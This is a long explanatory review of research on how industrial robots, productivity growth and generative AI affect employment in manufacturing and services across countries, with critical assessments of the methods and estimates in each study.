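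Their instrument is an index of the variety of tasks that robots do. It is low if nearly all robots weld and rises as robots spread into painting, packing and assembly. This variety should reflect technical progress, not the state of the labour market.

The large figure for emerging countries comes entirely from this instrument. In an ordinary regression, a 10% rise in the number of robots lowers employment there by 0.3%, which implies a total loss of 1.2% over the period. With the instrument, these figures are 3.4% and 14%. The 14% estimate uses 117 observations and has a confidence interval from about 5% to 23%. Carbonero and colleagues report no test of how well the index predicts robots. They also describe the index as country-level, but their regression includes a constant for each country. That constant would absorb any instrument that has the same value for all of a country's industries,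 so it is hard to see what variation remains.

Carbonero and colleagues checked their result for developed countries against Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimate that each robot in the United States reduced employment by 5.6 jobs. Applied to the developed countries, that estimate gives a loss of 0.57%, very close to theirs. Their result for emerging countries fails the same check. According to the paper, China, India and Brazil had about 1.27 billion workers and 211,000 robots in 2014. If robots had lowered employment by 14%, the three countries would have had about 206 million more jobs without them, or nearly 1,000 per robot. At 5.6 jobs per robot, the loss is about 1.2 million jobs, or 0.1%. Even if the 14% loss applies to only half of those workers, because the data leave out many services, it still implies almost 500 jobs lost per robot.

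The growth in robots that Carbonero and colleagues assume is also odd. They multiply their worldwide estimate by a 24% increase in robots over the nine years, but in de Vries and colleagues' data, which also come from the IFR, the average number of robots per thousand workers more than doubled between 2005 and 2015.

The paper reports one result on manufacturing's share of total employment, the measure closest to structural change. In emerging countries, more robots are associated with a lower manufacturing share in the ordinary regression, but the instrumented estimate is not significant. In developed countries, neither estimate is significant.

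Part of the disagreement between the two studies comes from what they measure. Suppose an industry in Indonesia has 100 workers, 60 of them in routine jobs, and robots displace 14 workers spread evenly across occupations. Carbonero and colleagues, who measure total employment, would record a 14% loss. De Vries and colleagues, who measure the share of workers in routine jobs, would record no change, because that share would still be 60%. But robots are unlikely to displace managers as readily as welders, so the difference in outcomes cannot explain much of the gap, and the instruments explain more of it. On the present evidence, a small loss in emerging countries is entirely possible, but a loss of 14% is not credible.

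### Robots in rich countries and jobs elsewhere

Carbonero and colleagues also tested whether robots in rich countries reduce employment in poorer ones by making it cheaper to produce at home. They estimate that robots reduced the share of inputs that developed countries buy from emerging ones by about 0.7%, and that this lowered employment in emerging countries by 5%. Both effects again appear only with the instrument. To check this link, they calculate that a 1% rise in robots would reduce these imports by $29 billion and wages paid in emerging countries by $23.7 billion. The similarity of these figures is less reassuring than they suggest, because wages would have to make up about four fifths of the value of the lost exports.

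Robots in one country could plausibly reduce employment in another. De Vries and colleagues cite research by Marius Faber, which found that American robots lowered the demand for labour in Mexican export industries. In their own data, the share of routine jobs in emerging countries fell more in industries where robots spread fastest worldwide, regardless of how many robots the country itself had. When they measured the worldwide trend with American or German robots alone, the link disappeared. A country-industry regression would normally miss job losses caused by robots abroad, because it counts a Mexican parts factory without robots as unaffected.

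### Manufacturing and services

The IFR has few figures for services, so Blanas, Gancia and Lee (2019), in *Who Is Afraid of Machines?*, measured robots through international trade. Their data cover 30 industries, nearly the whole economy, in 10 high-income countries. The main analysis covers 1982 to 2005, but the robot analysis starts in 1996, when trade figures for robots begin. They counted a country as more exposed to robots if it bought them from exporters whose sales to the rest of the world were growing quickly. They then multiplied that exposure by how routine each industry's work was.

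In manufacturing, robots lowered the employment of low-skilled workers, young workers and women. In services, they raised the employment of workers of all ages, especially men and people with a medium level of education. In both sectors, a larger share of income went to highly educated, older and male workers. Blanas and colleagues stress that the job losses they found are relative to other industries, so employment may not have fallen in absolute terms.

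The finding for services is the less reliable of the two. An insurance company with many routine clerks scores high on the measure if robot imports are growing fast in its country, even if the company has never bought a robot. The measure may therefore pick up software, or any other change that favoured routine service industries in those countries. In the study's data, software, like robots, was associated with fewer jobs for young, low-skilled and medium-skilled workers, while spending on computers and communications equipment was associated with more jobs for every group. These are correlations, and companies may invest in software because their workforce has already changed.

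The manufacturing finding fits the other studies better. Bekhtiar and colleagues also found changes in who works in industries that use robots, without a clear fall in total employment. The affected groups differ, however, because medium-skilled workers lost share in some of their regressions and low-skilled workers did not.

### Where the losses appear

Studies of local areas show the clearest job losses from robots. Carbonero and colleagues summarise findings that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people with jobs by 0.37 percentage points in American local labour markets and by 0.16 to 0.20 points in European ones. A study of German regions found no overall loss, because gains in service jobs offset the losses in factories.

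Local estimates can be negative even when industry estimates are near zero, because local estimates cover more of the affected workers. If a car plant installs robots and cuts its workforce, nearby cafés and suppliers lose customers and may cut jobs too. An industry regression does not attribute those job losses to carmaking's robots, and may even show them as a relative gain for carmaking.

Industry averages also combine factories that use robots with many that don't. Bekhtiar and colleagues cite a survey in which 1.55% of all German plants and 8.22% of manufacturing plants had robots. Even in carmaking and plastics, three quarters of plants had none. An industry's employment can therefore hold steady while plants with robots win orders from plants without them, whose workers may lose their jobs.

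The averages also do not show whether employers dismiss workers or hire fewer of them. In Germany, the harm fell mainly on young people entering the labour market. Workers who stayed with their firms earned more, while those who had to change firm or industry usually earned less.

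## Whether new service jobs make up for lost industrial jobs

Several studies have tried to measure the spillovers that comparisons between industries leave out. Most find that growth in services has roughly made up for the total number of factory jobs lost. But the evidence is weaker for the years since 2000, and the new jobs often went to people other than those who would have held the old ones.

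### How automation in one industry creates work in others

Suppose a parts factory pays 20 workers €50,000 a year each for tasks that robots could do. It replaces them with robots that cost €400,000 a year to own and run, saving €600,000 a year. Customers benefit through lower prices, or owners and remaining staff through higher incomes, and they spend part of the gain on restaurants, travel and health care. Carmakers that buy the cheaper parts can cut their own prices, sell more cars and give more work to hauliers and dealers. The €400,000 goes to the firms that build, program and repair the robots.

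The 20 workers used to spend their €1 million too, and local shops lose that business until the workers find new jobs. At first, then, the same money is only spent by different people. The country becomes richer when the 20 start producing something else, so the income channel has its full effect only if displaced workers find other work. Some of the new jobs may also appear abroad, for example if the robots come from Japan.

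### Productivity and jobs in 19 countries

The widest test of these channels comes from Autor and Salomons (2017), in *Robocalypse Now*, who used EU KLEMS data for 19 rich countries from 1970 to 2007. The data cover 28 industries and leave out farming and public administration. As their measure of technical progress, Autor and Salomons took growth in labour productivity, which is output per worker after inflation. For industry *i* in year *t* in each country, they estimated

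Δ ln *E*ᵢₜ = *β* Δ ln *P*ᵢₜ + Σ *γ*ₖ Δ ln *Q*ᵢ,ₜ₋ₖ + controls

where *E* is employment, *P* is the industry's own productivity and *Q* is average productivity in the country's other industries, in the same year and each of the three years before (*k* = 0 to 3). The own-industry effect is *β*, and the sum of the *γ* terms is the spillover.

In the version with the most controls, *β* is −0.255 and the spillover is +0.350. If productivity rises by 10% in one industry alone, that industry's employment falls by about 2.6%, as Baumol's argument predicts. If it rises by 10% in every industry, total employment rises by about 1%, which is not statistically significant. Without controls for year and industry, the net gain is twice as large and statistically significant. Year controls remove any gain shared by all the countries, so the true gain could be closer to the larger estimate.

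Autor and Salomons then let both effects differ by sector. The last two columns of the table show what their estimates imply for an economy of 1,000 workers when productivity rises by 10% in one sector. The economy has 100 workers in mining, utilities and construction, 200 in manufacturing, 150 in education and health, 350 in low-tech services (such as shops, transport and hotels) and 200 in high-tech services (such as finance, telecoms and business services). Asterisks mark spillovers that are not statistically distinguishable from zero.

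| Sector where productivity rises | Own-industry effect | Spillover | Jobs lost in the sector's own industries | Jobs gained through spillovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mining, utilities, construction | −0.317 | +0.007* | 3.2 | 0.7 |
| Manufacturing | −0.148 | +0.054* | 3.0 | 5.4 |
| Education and health | −0.359 | +0.089 | 5.4 | 8.9 |
| Low-tech services | −0.347 | +0.167 | 12.1 | 16.7 |
| High-tech services | −0.229 | +0.071 | 4.6 | 7.1 |

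Productivity gains in services raise employment in other sectors more than gains in manufacturing do. Low-tech services have the largest spillover, probably because they are the largest sector, so a price cut there leaves households with more money to spend. Manufacturing's spillover is small, but its productivity grew more than twice as fast as any other sector's, so the effect adds up over the decades. Gains in mining, utilities and construction reduce total employment.

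By these estimates, productivity growth over the whole period cut employment by more than 15% through its effects within the same industry and raised it by more than 20% through spillovers to other industries. It raised the proportion of working-age people with jobs by 3.6 percentage points on average, and by between 1 and 6 points depending on the country. That is a small gain over 37 years in which manufacturing's share of employment fell by more than 15 points. Most of the growth in the number of jobs followed population growth.

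Productivity growth is much broader than automation, as Autor and Salomons acknowledge. A company that moves its most labour-intensive work abroad raises output per worker at home without buying a machine. Employment is also on both sides of the equation, since productivity is output divided by the number of workers. If a statistical office misses 5% of an industry's workers one year, employment appears to fall by 5% and productivity to rise by 5.3%, so the mistake alone makes *β* more negative. When Autor and Salomons used total factor productivity, which avoids much of this problem, the own-industry effect shrank to −0.08 and the net effect rose to +0.29. They put less weight on these results because total factor productivity is a residual, but the results suggest that their main estimate of the losses is too high.

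They also tested for the income channel directly, using consumption data from 1995 to 2009. A 1% rise in an industry's productivity raised consumption of its own products by about 0.46%, which was too little to keep its employment from falling. Productivity growth in the rest of the economy had no detectable effect on consumption of the industry's products. That estimate is very imprecise (+0.07, with a standard error of 0.35), so it neither supports nor refutes the income channel.

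### Smaller gains in later decades

The net gain comes mostly from the 1970s, when manufacturing had an own-industry effect of −0.04 and a spillover of +0.24. By the 2000s, it had an own-industry effect of −0.29 and a spillover of −0.06, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the economy of 1,000 workers, with 200 still in manufacturing, a 10% rise in factory productivity adds about 23 jobs at the 1970s rates. At the 2000s rates it removes 11, or about six if the spillover is zero.

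Autor and Salomons suggest that by the 2000s people may already have had most of the factory goods they wanted, that newer technology may replace more labour, or that imports may have met more of the extra demand. The last explanation fits the rise of China and would mean that trade was partly responsible for the missing jobs. They draw no firm conclusion from the 2000s because their data stop just before the financial crisis and preliminary results for later years pointed to a recovery.

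In 2018 the same two economists published a follow-up, *Is Automation Labor Share-Displacing?*, which also tracked labour's share of income. They again found a net gain in employment, but labour's share fell. Both can happen at once. For example, if output grows by 10% while employment grows by 2% and average pay by 4%, total pay grows by only about 6%, so workers receive a smaller share of income.

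Lakkineni (2025), in *Innovations and Work*, repeated the 2018 analysis for 12 countries from 1995 to 2020. To keep a country's own booms and slumps out of the measure, Lakkineni used the average growth of total factor productivity in the same industry in the other countries. Labour's share again fell, and the net effect on employment was still positive but much smaller than in the 2018 analysis.

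Even that small gain looks doubtful. In Lakkineni's estimates, a rise of one standard deviation in an industry's productivity growth lowers its own employment by about 0.72% and raises its output by about 2.1%. Each 1% of extra output in the rest of the economy raises an industry's employment by 0.26%. If productivity growth rose this much in every industry, the extra demand would add about 0.55% to employment, less than the 0.72% lost. Total employment would rise only if cheaper inputs more than made up the difference, and the estimated effect of more productive suppliers (+0.29) is smaller than its standard error (0.43).

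The estimated demand effect depends on which controls the regression includes. It is 0.26% when the regression controls only for broad sector, but −0.47% and no longer statistically significant when Lakkineni adds controls for country, year and the business cycle. Lakkineni writes that the total uses the second estimate, which would make the demand effect a loss, yet describes the effect as a gain.

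Lakkineni suggests that recent technologies, such as advanced robots and AI, may be less favourable to jobs than older ones. But the new study differs from the old in its period, its countries, its controls and the time it allows for effects to appear (seven years instead of five), and any of these could have shrunk the gain. Running the same specification on the years before and after 2007 would separate the effect of the period from the others much better.

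### Germany and the United States

Studies of local areas measure automation by counting robots instead of relying on productivity. *Adjusting to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2018) compared 402 German counties, using a shift-share measure of robot growth based on each county's industries in 1994, with robot purchases in seven other European countries as instruments. *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) applied nearly the same design to American commuting zones and reached a much gloomier result.

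| | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Years studied | 1994–2014 | 1990–2007 |
| Robots per 1,000 workers, 1994 | almost 2 | about 0.5 |
| Robots per 1,000 workers, 2014 | 7.6 | 1.6 |
| Manufacturing's share of employment, 2014 | about 25% | under 9% |
| Change in all jobs per extra robot | −0.6 (indistinguishable from zero) | −3 to −6 |

In Germany, one more robot per 1,000 workers lowered a county's manufacturing employment by 0.38% and raised its employment outside manufacturing by 0.43%, leaving total employment unchanged. Most of the new jobs were in business services, such as IT, cleaning and security, where employment grew by 0.76%. Employment in consumer services, such as restaurants and hairdressers, grew by 0.21%, which was not statistically significant, and employment in construction and the public sector hardly changed. Dauth and colleagues conclude that spending by local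 firms created the new jobs, so it seems to have mattered more than spending by richer households.

Some of the gain in service jobs may come from contracting-out, which has grown in Germany. Dauth and colleagues leave the question open. Escaith's figures show no such effect in the older EU members as a whole, but there could still be one in the counties with the most robots.

Dauth and colleagues estimate that each robot in Germany replaced 2.11 manufacturing jobs. They put the gain in services at almost two jobs per robot, but their formula gives about 1.5, which produces the net loss of 0.6 in the table. Germany added about 130,000 robots over the period, so these estimates imply that robots removed some 277,000 manufacturing jobs, or 23% of the sector's decline. That calculation assumes that an effect estimated by comparing counties with each other holds for the country as a whole.

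The contrast with the United States is also less certain than the point estimates suggest. The 95% confidence interval for the German head count runs from about five jobs lost per robot to four gained, so it includes most of the American range. When Dauth and colleagues measured the change in employment as a percentage, the interval was narrower, from about 2.3 jobs lost to 2.4 gained, and it excluded the American estimates. Germany very probably did better than the United States, but the data do not show precisely how much better.

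Several things could explain the difference. German companies build many of the world's robots, so part of the spending on robots stays in the country. Germany also exports a great deal, and cheaper production may have won its carmakers customers abroad. Employment protection and workers' knowledge of their own firm may have made German employers reluctant to dismiss people. Dauth and colleagues also found that robots reduced employment more in industries where wage agreements bind the whole industry than where firms negotiate their own, which suggests that some workers kept their jobs by accepting lower pay rises. Neither study tests these explanations directly. The studies also cover different periods, and the American one includes most of the surge in imports from China, although Acemoglu and Restrepo tried to separate the effect of those imports from that of robots.

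Robots in Germany shifted income as well as jobs. Between 2004 and 2014, output per worker grew 1.75% more in a county at the 75th percentile of robot exposure than in one at the 25th, and labour's share of income fell by 1.32 percentage points more. The 2018 cross-country study also found stable employment with a smaller share of income going to workers.

### Robots and software in EU regions

Earlier studies of European regions had found that robots reduced total employment. In *Industrial Robots, and Information and Communication Technology*, Jestl (2022) questioned their employment data, which had gaps and changes of definition, and built a consistent dataset for 270 regions in 23 countries from 2001 to 2016. Using these data, Jestl found no overall loss of employment from robots.

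In Jestl's estimates, one more robot per 1,000 workers lowered the share of working-age people with manufacturing jobs by 0.127 percentage points and raised the share with other jobs by 0.128 points. If 65% of working-age people have jobs, each robot eliminated about two manufacturing jobs, close to the German figure, and added about two jobs elsewhere. Only the loss is statistically significant, so the two effects may not cancel out even though the estimates are nearly equal.

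In the regional data, makers of cars and other vehicles lost jobs, as did electronics and the chemicals and plastics group. Among services, jobs clearly grew in trade, transport and hospitality, and in professional and support services. Finance and property had no clear gain, and neither did public administration, education and the other remaining services. Professional and support services resemble the business services that grew in Germany. Extra household spending would show up in trade, transport and hospitality, which includes shops and restaurants.

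By contrast, an extra €1,000 of software and databases per worker lowered the share of working-age people with jobs by 0.195 points, and most of that loss was outside manufacturing. If this result is right, service jobs were disappearing along with industrial ones rather than making up for them. Computer hardware raised factory employment, and communications equipment made no difference.

However, there are good reasons to doubt that software lowered the employment rate. Its estimated effect on growth in the number of jobs is slightly positive and insignificant. The employment rate can fall without a loss of jobs only if the working-age population grows, so regions that added more software may simply have attracted more students and migrants. Jestl also had no strong instrument for software and used ordinary regression instead. The estimated effect on the employment rate is also suspiciously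 large. A typical region added roughly €13,000 of software per worker, which would imply an employment rate about 2.5 points lower.

### Jobs in global supply chains

Service jobs can also depend on factories in other countries. *Exposure to Digital Automation and Jobs in Global Value Chains*, a preliminary draft by Bontadini, Ciarli and colleagues (2026), uses OECD tables that trace each country's jobs to the final buyers of what they help produce. Foreign buyers support roughly one job in four in small open economies such as Belgium and Slovakia.

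Bontadini and colleagues treat an industry's employment as the number of workers it needs per euro of value added, multiplied by its share of the value in each supply chain and by final demand. If an industry with 100 workers comes to need 20% fewer workers per euro, while its share of the chains rises by 5% and demand grows by 25%, it ends up with 100 × 0.80 × 1.05 × 1.25 = 105 workers. They calculate each factor's contribution for many countries and industries, then check how the factors vary with exposure to nine families of digital automation technology.

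In manufacturing, exposure to automation was associated with higher productivity, which reduces the number of workers needed. In services, it was associated with larger markets at home and through supply chains. Between 2012 and 2019, a growing role in supply chains added jobs in transport, internet services, and administrative and business services. Only three manufacturing groups (electronics, electrical equipment and textiles) gained many jobs this way, and productivity growth largely offset those gains. This pattern is consistent with automated factories buying more from service firms. However, the results are correlations, and Bontadini and colleagues found them only for some of the nine technologies.

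The method also overstates how closely productivity and demand offset each other, because it measures value added in current prices. If hairdressers raise their prices by 25% and give the same number of haircuts, the decomposition shows fewer workers per euro of value added and an offsetting rise in demand, even though technology has not changed.

### Who gets the service jobs

Even when an economy gains as many service jobs as it loses in industry, the same workers do not necessarily move from one to the other. Dauth and colleagues followed about a million German manufacturing workers, aged 22 to 44 in 1994, for 20 years. Workers in the industries that added the most robots (the 90th percentile) spent about 58 more days in employment than similar workers in those that added the fewest (the 10th percentile). They spent an estimated 900 more days with their original employer, nearly half of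 that extra time in a different occupation, and 310 fewer days in service jobs.

The more exposed workers had more secure jobs, but their wages grew more slowly. On the main estimate, their average wages over the 20 years were about 3% lower than those of less exposed workers. Dauth and colleagues give 4.9%, which appears to come from an estimate that excludes the car industry. Machine operators lost the most, while engineers and other technical staff gained. Workers who had completed an apprenticeship, three quarters of the sample, lost more than those with degrees.

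The factory jobs disappeared because companies hired fewer young people. In a county that added 7.6 robots per 1,000 workers, the probability that someone's first job was in manufacturing fell by about one percentage point. The average age of factory workers there rose and that of other workers fell, as would happen if school-leavers were taking service jobs instead. Wages outside manufacturing rose slightly in the counties with more robots. But the study does not compare what a young person earned in a call centre with what the same person would have earned on an assembly line, which would be the best evidence of whether the new jobs were a fair replacement.

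Evidence from other countries seems at first to contradict the German result. In *The Impact of Robots on Labour Market Transitions in Europe*, Bachmann, Gonschor and colleagues (2022) estimated from labour force surveys in 16 countries between 2000 and 2017 that robots slightly lowered workers' chance of becoming unemployed and slightly raised unemployed people's chance of finding work. The benefits were largest in countries with low or average labour costs. In Slovenia, in the middle of the range, robots lowered the risk of losing a job by an estimated 0.07 percentage points, against an average yearly risk of about 4%. Bachmann and colleagues calculate that by 2017 robots had raised employment by 1–2% of the working-age population. In most countries young and middle-aged workers gained and older workers lost.

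Much of the conflict between findings on young people comes from which people the surveys can follow. Bachmann and colleagues excluded anyone moving into or out of the labour force, because the surveys do not record enough about their previous work. A school-leaver who cannot get a factory apprenticeship and takes a shop job never appears as unemployed, so the study's estimates would miss the harm found in Germany. The same exclusion leaves out older workers who retire early after losing a job, so older workers' losses may be larger than estimated. Germany is also among the countries with high labour costs, where the benefits were smallest.

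The survey study also cannot show whether factory workers move into services. It assigns people who find work the robot exposure of their new occupation, and people who stay unemployed the robot exposure of their old one. A laid-off welder who becomes a care assistant therefore counts as finding work in an occupation with few robots, while one who is still looking counts as failing to find work in an occupation with many. This probably makes robots look worse for job finding than they are, and it hides moves from factories into services.

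Education limits who can make that move. Autor and Salomons found that services employ disproportionately many people with high or low levels of education, so the shift out of manufacturing has favoured both groups, especially the highly educated, over those in between. The growth of finance and health care creates plenty of vacancies, but the better-paid ones usually require a qualification that a skilled machinist without a degree does not have.

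## What AI is doing to employment in services

The service jobs that have made up for lost factory work are now open to automation too. Generative AI, the technology behind products like ChatGPT, produces and processes text, code and images, so it can take over parts of drafting, bookkeeping, programming and customer service. It is little use for welding or bricklaying. Industrial robots went mostly to factories, especially carmakers', whereas generative AI is reaching offices in every industry at once, and most office workers work in services.

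In France, about 4.5 million employees hold the jobs most exposed to generative AI (Loupia, 2026, *Les femmes occupent 63 % des postes les plus exposés à l'IA*). Women hold 63% of these jobs, compared with 49.5% of all jobs. Accounting, administrative and secretarial staff are the most exposed. Some of these employees work for manufacturers, so official statistics count them in industry.

Generative AI has also spread faster than robots did. In a Banque de France survey from early 2026, 67% of firms with 20 or more employees used it (Genre and Parpais 2026). The share was 64% among firms with 20 to 49 employees and more than 80% among those with 500 or more. In the German survey that Bekhtiar and colleagues cite, fewer than one in ten manufacturing plants had a robot. But the French figure includes firms that were only experimenting, and only 31% of the firms using generative AI had seen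 any productivity gain, so large effects on employment by that spring would be surprising.

### From an occupation's tasks to a country's exposure

The best-known exposure scores for generative AI come from Tyna Eloundou and co-authors, who in 2024 published ratings for the tasks in O\*NET, an American database of what people do in each occupation. A task counts fully if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, with no loss of quality, and counts half if the model would need extra software to do so. If a model alone could halve the time for three of an occupation's ten tasks, and a model with extra software could do so for another four, the occupation scores 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5.

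Researchers calculate a sector's score by averaging these scores over its workers. The table shows this calculation for two invented countries with 100 workers each, using scores of 0.5 for office and professional work, 0.2 for face-to-face services such as care and shop work, and 0.1 for manual work.

| | Office and professional workers | Face-to-face service workers | Manual workers | Average exposure |
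|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richer country: agriculture | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0.10 |
| Richer country: industry | 5 | 0 | 20 | 0.18 |
| Richer country: services | 30 | 30 | 10 | 0.31 |
| Richer country: total | 35 | 30 | 35 | 0.27 |
| Poorer country: agriculture | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0.10 |
| Poorer country: industry | 1 | 0 | 14 | 0.13 |
| Poorer country: services | 7 | 20 | 8 | 0.24 |
| Poorer country: total | 8 | 20 | 72 | 0.15 |

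Services employ 70% of the richer country's workers and account for 81% of its exposure to AI. The poorer country is less exposed mainly because so many of its people farm, but its service sector is also less exposed because it has fewer office workers.

Published figures often count the jobs above some threshold instead of averaging the scores. If the threshold is 0.4, 35% of jobs in the richer country are exposed and 8% in the poorer one, a ratio of more than four to one, while the averages differ by less than two to one. The choice of threshold also explains much of the variation between published figures. Under the ILO's index of exposure to generative AI, revised in 2025, a quarter of the world's workers are in occupations with some exposure (34% in high-income countries and 11% in low-income ones), but only 3.3% are in the most exposed category.

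A 2026 World Bank report separates jobs that AI might automate from jobs that it might make more productive. About 14.2% of jobs in rich countries are at risk of automation, compared with 4.5% in low- and middle-income countries (Kitson 2026, *AI threatens jobs mainly in wealthy countries, World Bank report shows*). The shares that could become more productive are closer, at 18.7% and 16.2%. Poorer countries therefore have relatively few office jobs that AI could take over but nearly as large a share of jobs that it could help with, provided that they have reliable electricity and internet access.

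These figures do not forecast job loss. Under Bessen's rule, the same exposure can lead to job gains or losses, depending on how much more customers buy when the price falls. The scores also do not account for whether firms adopt the technology or create new tasks for people. They become outdated quickly, too. Eloundou and co-authors based their ratings on GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, and current systems can do far more.

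### The Global Automation Atlas

Most cross-country studies give an occupation the same score everywhere. *Global Automation Atlas* (Garg, Crosta and Baier, 2026) instead scored tasks separately for each country. It used a language model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, to judge 18,797 tasks from O\*NET under the conditions of each of 124 economies, which together have about 99% of the world's people and output. This produced 2.3 million judgements.

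The model assigned each task in each country one of four levels of exposure. At level 0, current technology cannot credibly reduce the labour the task needs. At level 1, it may help the worker without saving much labour. At level 2, it could take over a meaningful part of the task while people remain central, and at level 3 it could take over most of it. Garg and colleagues call tasks at levels 2 and 3 exposed. The model also recorded how the automation would work, whether it would replace workers or help them, and whether AI would be central to it. The atlas therefore covers robots and ordinary software as well as AI.

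The share of exposed tasks ranges from 3.3% in South Sudan to 61.6% in China. It rises with income but varies widely among middle-income countries. The percentages are shares of a list of American tasks, about 620 of them for South Sudan and 11,600 for China. Each task counts equally however many people do it, so in South Sudan a loan officer's task counts as much as a farmhand's. The atlas therefore does not imply that machines could do 61.6% of the work in China.

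| | Low-income countries | High-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based software, share of exposed tasks | more than 50% | about 25% |
| Robots and other physical machines, share of exposed tasks | about 5% | about 25% |
| AI central to the automation, share of exposed tasks | about 35% | more than 70% |
| Tasks exposed under American conditions but not under local ones | 43.2% | 6.7% |
| Correlation of the occupation ranking with the American one (median) | 0.76 | 0.95 |

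Rule-based software, such as payroll and claims-routing programs, follows fixed instructions and does not require AI. It accounts for most of what poor countries could automate today. Clerical occupations are exposed to automation even in low-income countries, whereas factory occupations become exposed at higher incomes, where firms can afford the machinery. A poor country could therefore automate some of its office work, most of it in services, before it has many factory jobs to automate.

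Scoring each country's exposure to AI separately matters most for poor countries. Applying American scores to a low-income country would wrongly mark 43.2% of all tasks as exposed, so earlier exposure figures for the poorest countries are likely to be too high. Separate scores make little difference in rich countries, so comparisons among them can probably keep using common scores. Even in poor countries, the ranking of occupations is broadly similar to the American one, and differences specific to one occupation in one country account for only 7.3% of the variation in exposure.

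A language model asked about South Sudan may give low scores simply because its training data show that the country is poor. Garg and colleagues tested the scores against what firms and people do. The country-specific scores predicted firms' use of technology better than fixed scores in 11 of 12 countries, and adding them to other measures improved predictions of firms' AI use in 19 of 23. Each country's predictions came from a model fitted without that country. These tests show that the scores contain useful information, but scores that reflected only a country's general level of development would also do fairly well on them.

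A stricter test compares the same activity across countries after removing each country's overall level. People used Anthropic's Claude relatively more for an activity in countries where the atlas rated that activity as more exposed. The standardised association was about 0.2 for broad activities but only about 0.02 for individual tasks, so the atlas's broad patterns are more trustworthy than its score for a single task in a single country. Its task list is also a limitation because it describes American jobs and fits informal work badly.

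In every country, tasks where technology would only replace labour outnumber those where it would only help the worker. But for roughly 45% to 55% of exposed tasks, either is possible, and the outcome depends on how employers organise the work. Some other patterns are fragile. For example, countries with more informal work have a larger share of exposed tasks where technology would only replace labour, but this relationship reverses when Garg and colleagues control for income per person.

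### American payroll records

Stefania Albanesi and co-authors found that in 16 European countries between 2011 and 2019, before generative AI, occupations more exposed to AI gained employment share within each sector. AI then mostly meant software that recognised images or made predictions. Ranking 25 percentiles higher in exposure was associated with a share roughly 3% or 4% larger, depending on the measure of exposure. The gains were concentrated in occupations with many young and highly skilled workers. These effects are relative, since one occupation's share can rise only if another's falls.

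Young workers now show the clearest sign of harm. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, an American payroll company, to follow a fixed set of firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026. The firms had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in total. The study sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, mostly using the ratings by Eloundou and co-authors.

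Employment in these firms rose by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026. It rose by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so there was no widespread displacement. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10% in the other three. The headline finding is that employment of exposed young workers is 19% below where it would be had it kept pace with the other three (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). Almost half of this gap comes from growth in the other occupations, so it does not mean that 19% of exposed young workers lost their jobs. The gap was 15% in July 2025, and older workers have no comparable gap.

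Employers produced this gap by hiring fewer young people. Young workers became less likely to leave their jobs after 2022, and the decline was no smaller in the occupations most exposed to AI than in the others. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research by Hyman and co-authors that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed graduates in California.

Employers may also have hired fewer young office workers for reasons other than AI. Interest rates rose in 2022, many firms had hired too many people during the pandemic, and remote work made it easier to send jobs abroad. The table shows how the gap in employment growth between the most and least AI-exposed fifths of occupations changes, for workers aged 22 to 25, when the regression controls for such factors. The gaps are in percentage points, and asterisks mark those that are not statistically distinguishable from zero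 at the 5% level.

| Controls | Firms followed since 2018 | Firms followed since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Exposure to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Whether the job can be done remotely | −17.3 | −17.1 |
| Extent of working from home | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of workers with a college education | −9.1\* | −5.9\* |
| Interest rates, working from home and education | −8.0\* | −5.1\* |

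Interest rates and remote work explain little of the gap. Controlling for education halves it in one sample and cuts it by more than two thirds in the other. The market for new graduates may have weakened for reasons unrelated to AI, or the control may remove part of AI's own effect, because AI is best at the kind of knowledge that people learn from textbooks. The regression cannot separate these two explanations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar divergence in jobs that don't require a degree, which is evidence against a weak graduate market being the only cause.

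There are two other reasons for caution. Exposed and unexposed occupations were already moving apart during the pandemic, although by November 2022 they had returned to roughly their earlier positions. The sample also overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, and the gap is smaller in national surveys. The researchers describe their results as early descriptive indicators and do not claim to have measured AI's causal effect.

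The best evidence that AI is involved comes from how people use it. Anthropic publishes data on which tasks users bring to Claude and whether they hand over the whole task or work through it with the model. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew about ten percentage points more slowly for each standard deviation by which an occupation's use leaned towards handing tasks over. This link weakened steadily with age. Working through tasks with the model had no such link for the young, and was associated with slightly faster growth, about 2.4 points, for workers aged 41 to 49. A slump caused by interest rates or remote work would not obviously follow this pattern. However, the data cover only Claude users, and a model sorted their conversations into the two types.

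### France and Canada

In France, permanent hires of young people have also fallen more since late 2022 in occupations where generative AI can most easily do or assist with the work, according to Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues' *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (2026). The study covers more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29.

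That is a lot of contracts for people starting their careers, but it equals only about 1.7% of the 4.5 million employees in the most exposed jobs. Fewer people also left their jobs, which helped keep head counts up. Bergeaud and colleagues found that firms reporting intensive use of AI had about the same total employment as other firms.

Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports that junior hiring in French office occupations fell by 28% and that jobs people can do from home are easier to automate. In the American figures, controlling for remote work barely reduces the gap, which suggests that remote work marks exposed jobs more than it causes their decline.

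Canadian evidence that AI is affecting employment is weaker. A Statistics Canada study from January 2026, Mehdi and Frenette's *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025 in occupations at all levels of exposure to AI. Growth was weaker for people under 30, but also for people without a bachelor's degree (Academica, *StatCan analysis examines impact of generative AI on workforce*). AI does not easily explain the second result, because graduates tend to hold the more exposed jobs. Mehdi and Frenette add that some of these trends began before generative AI, and that trade tensions with the United States and rapid population changes may have contributed.

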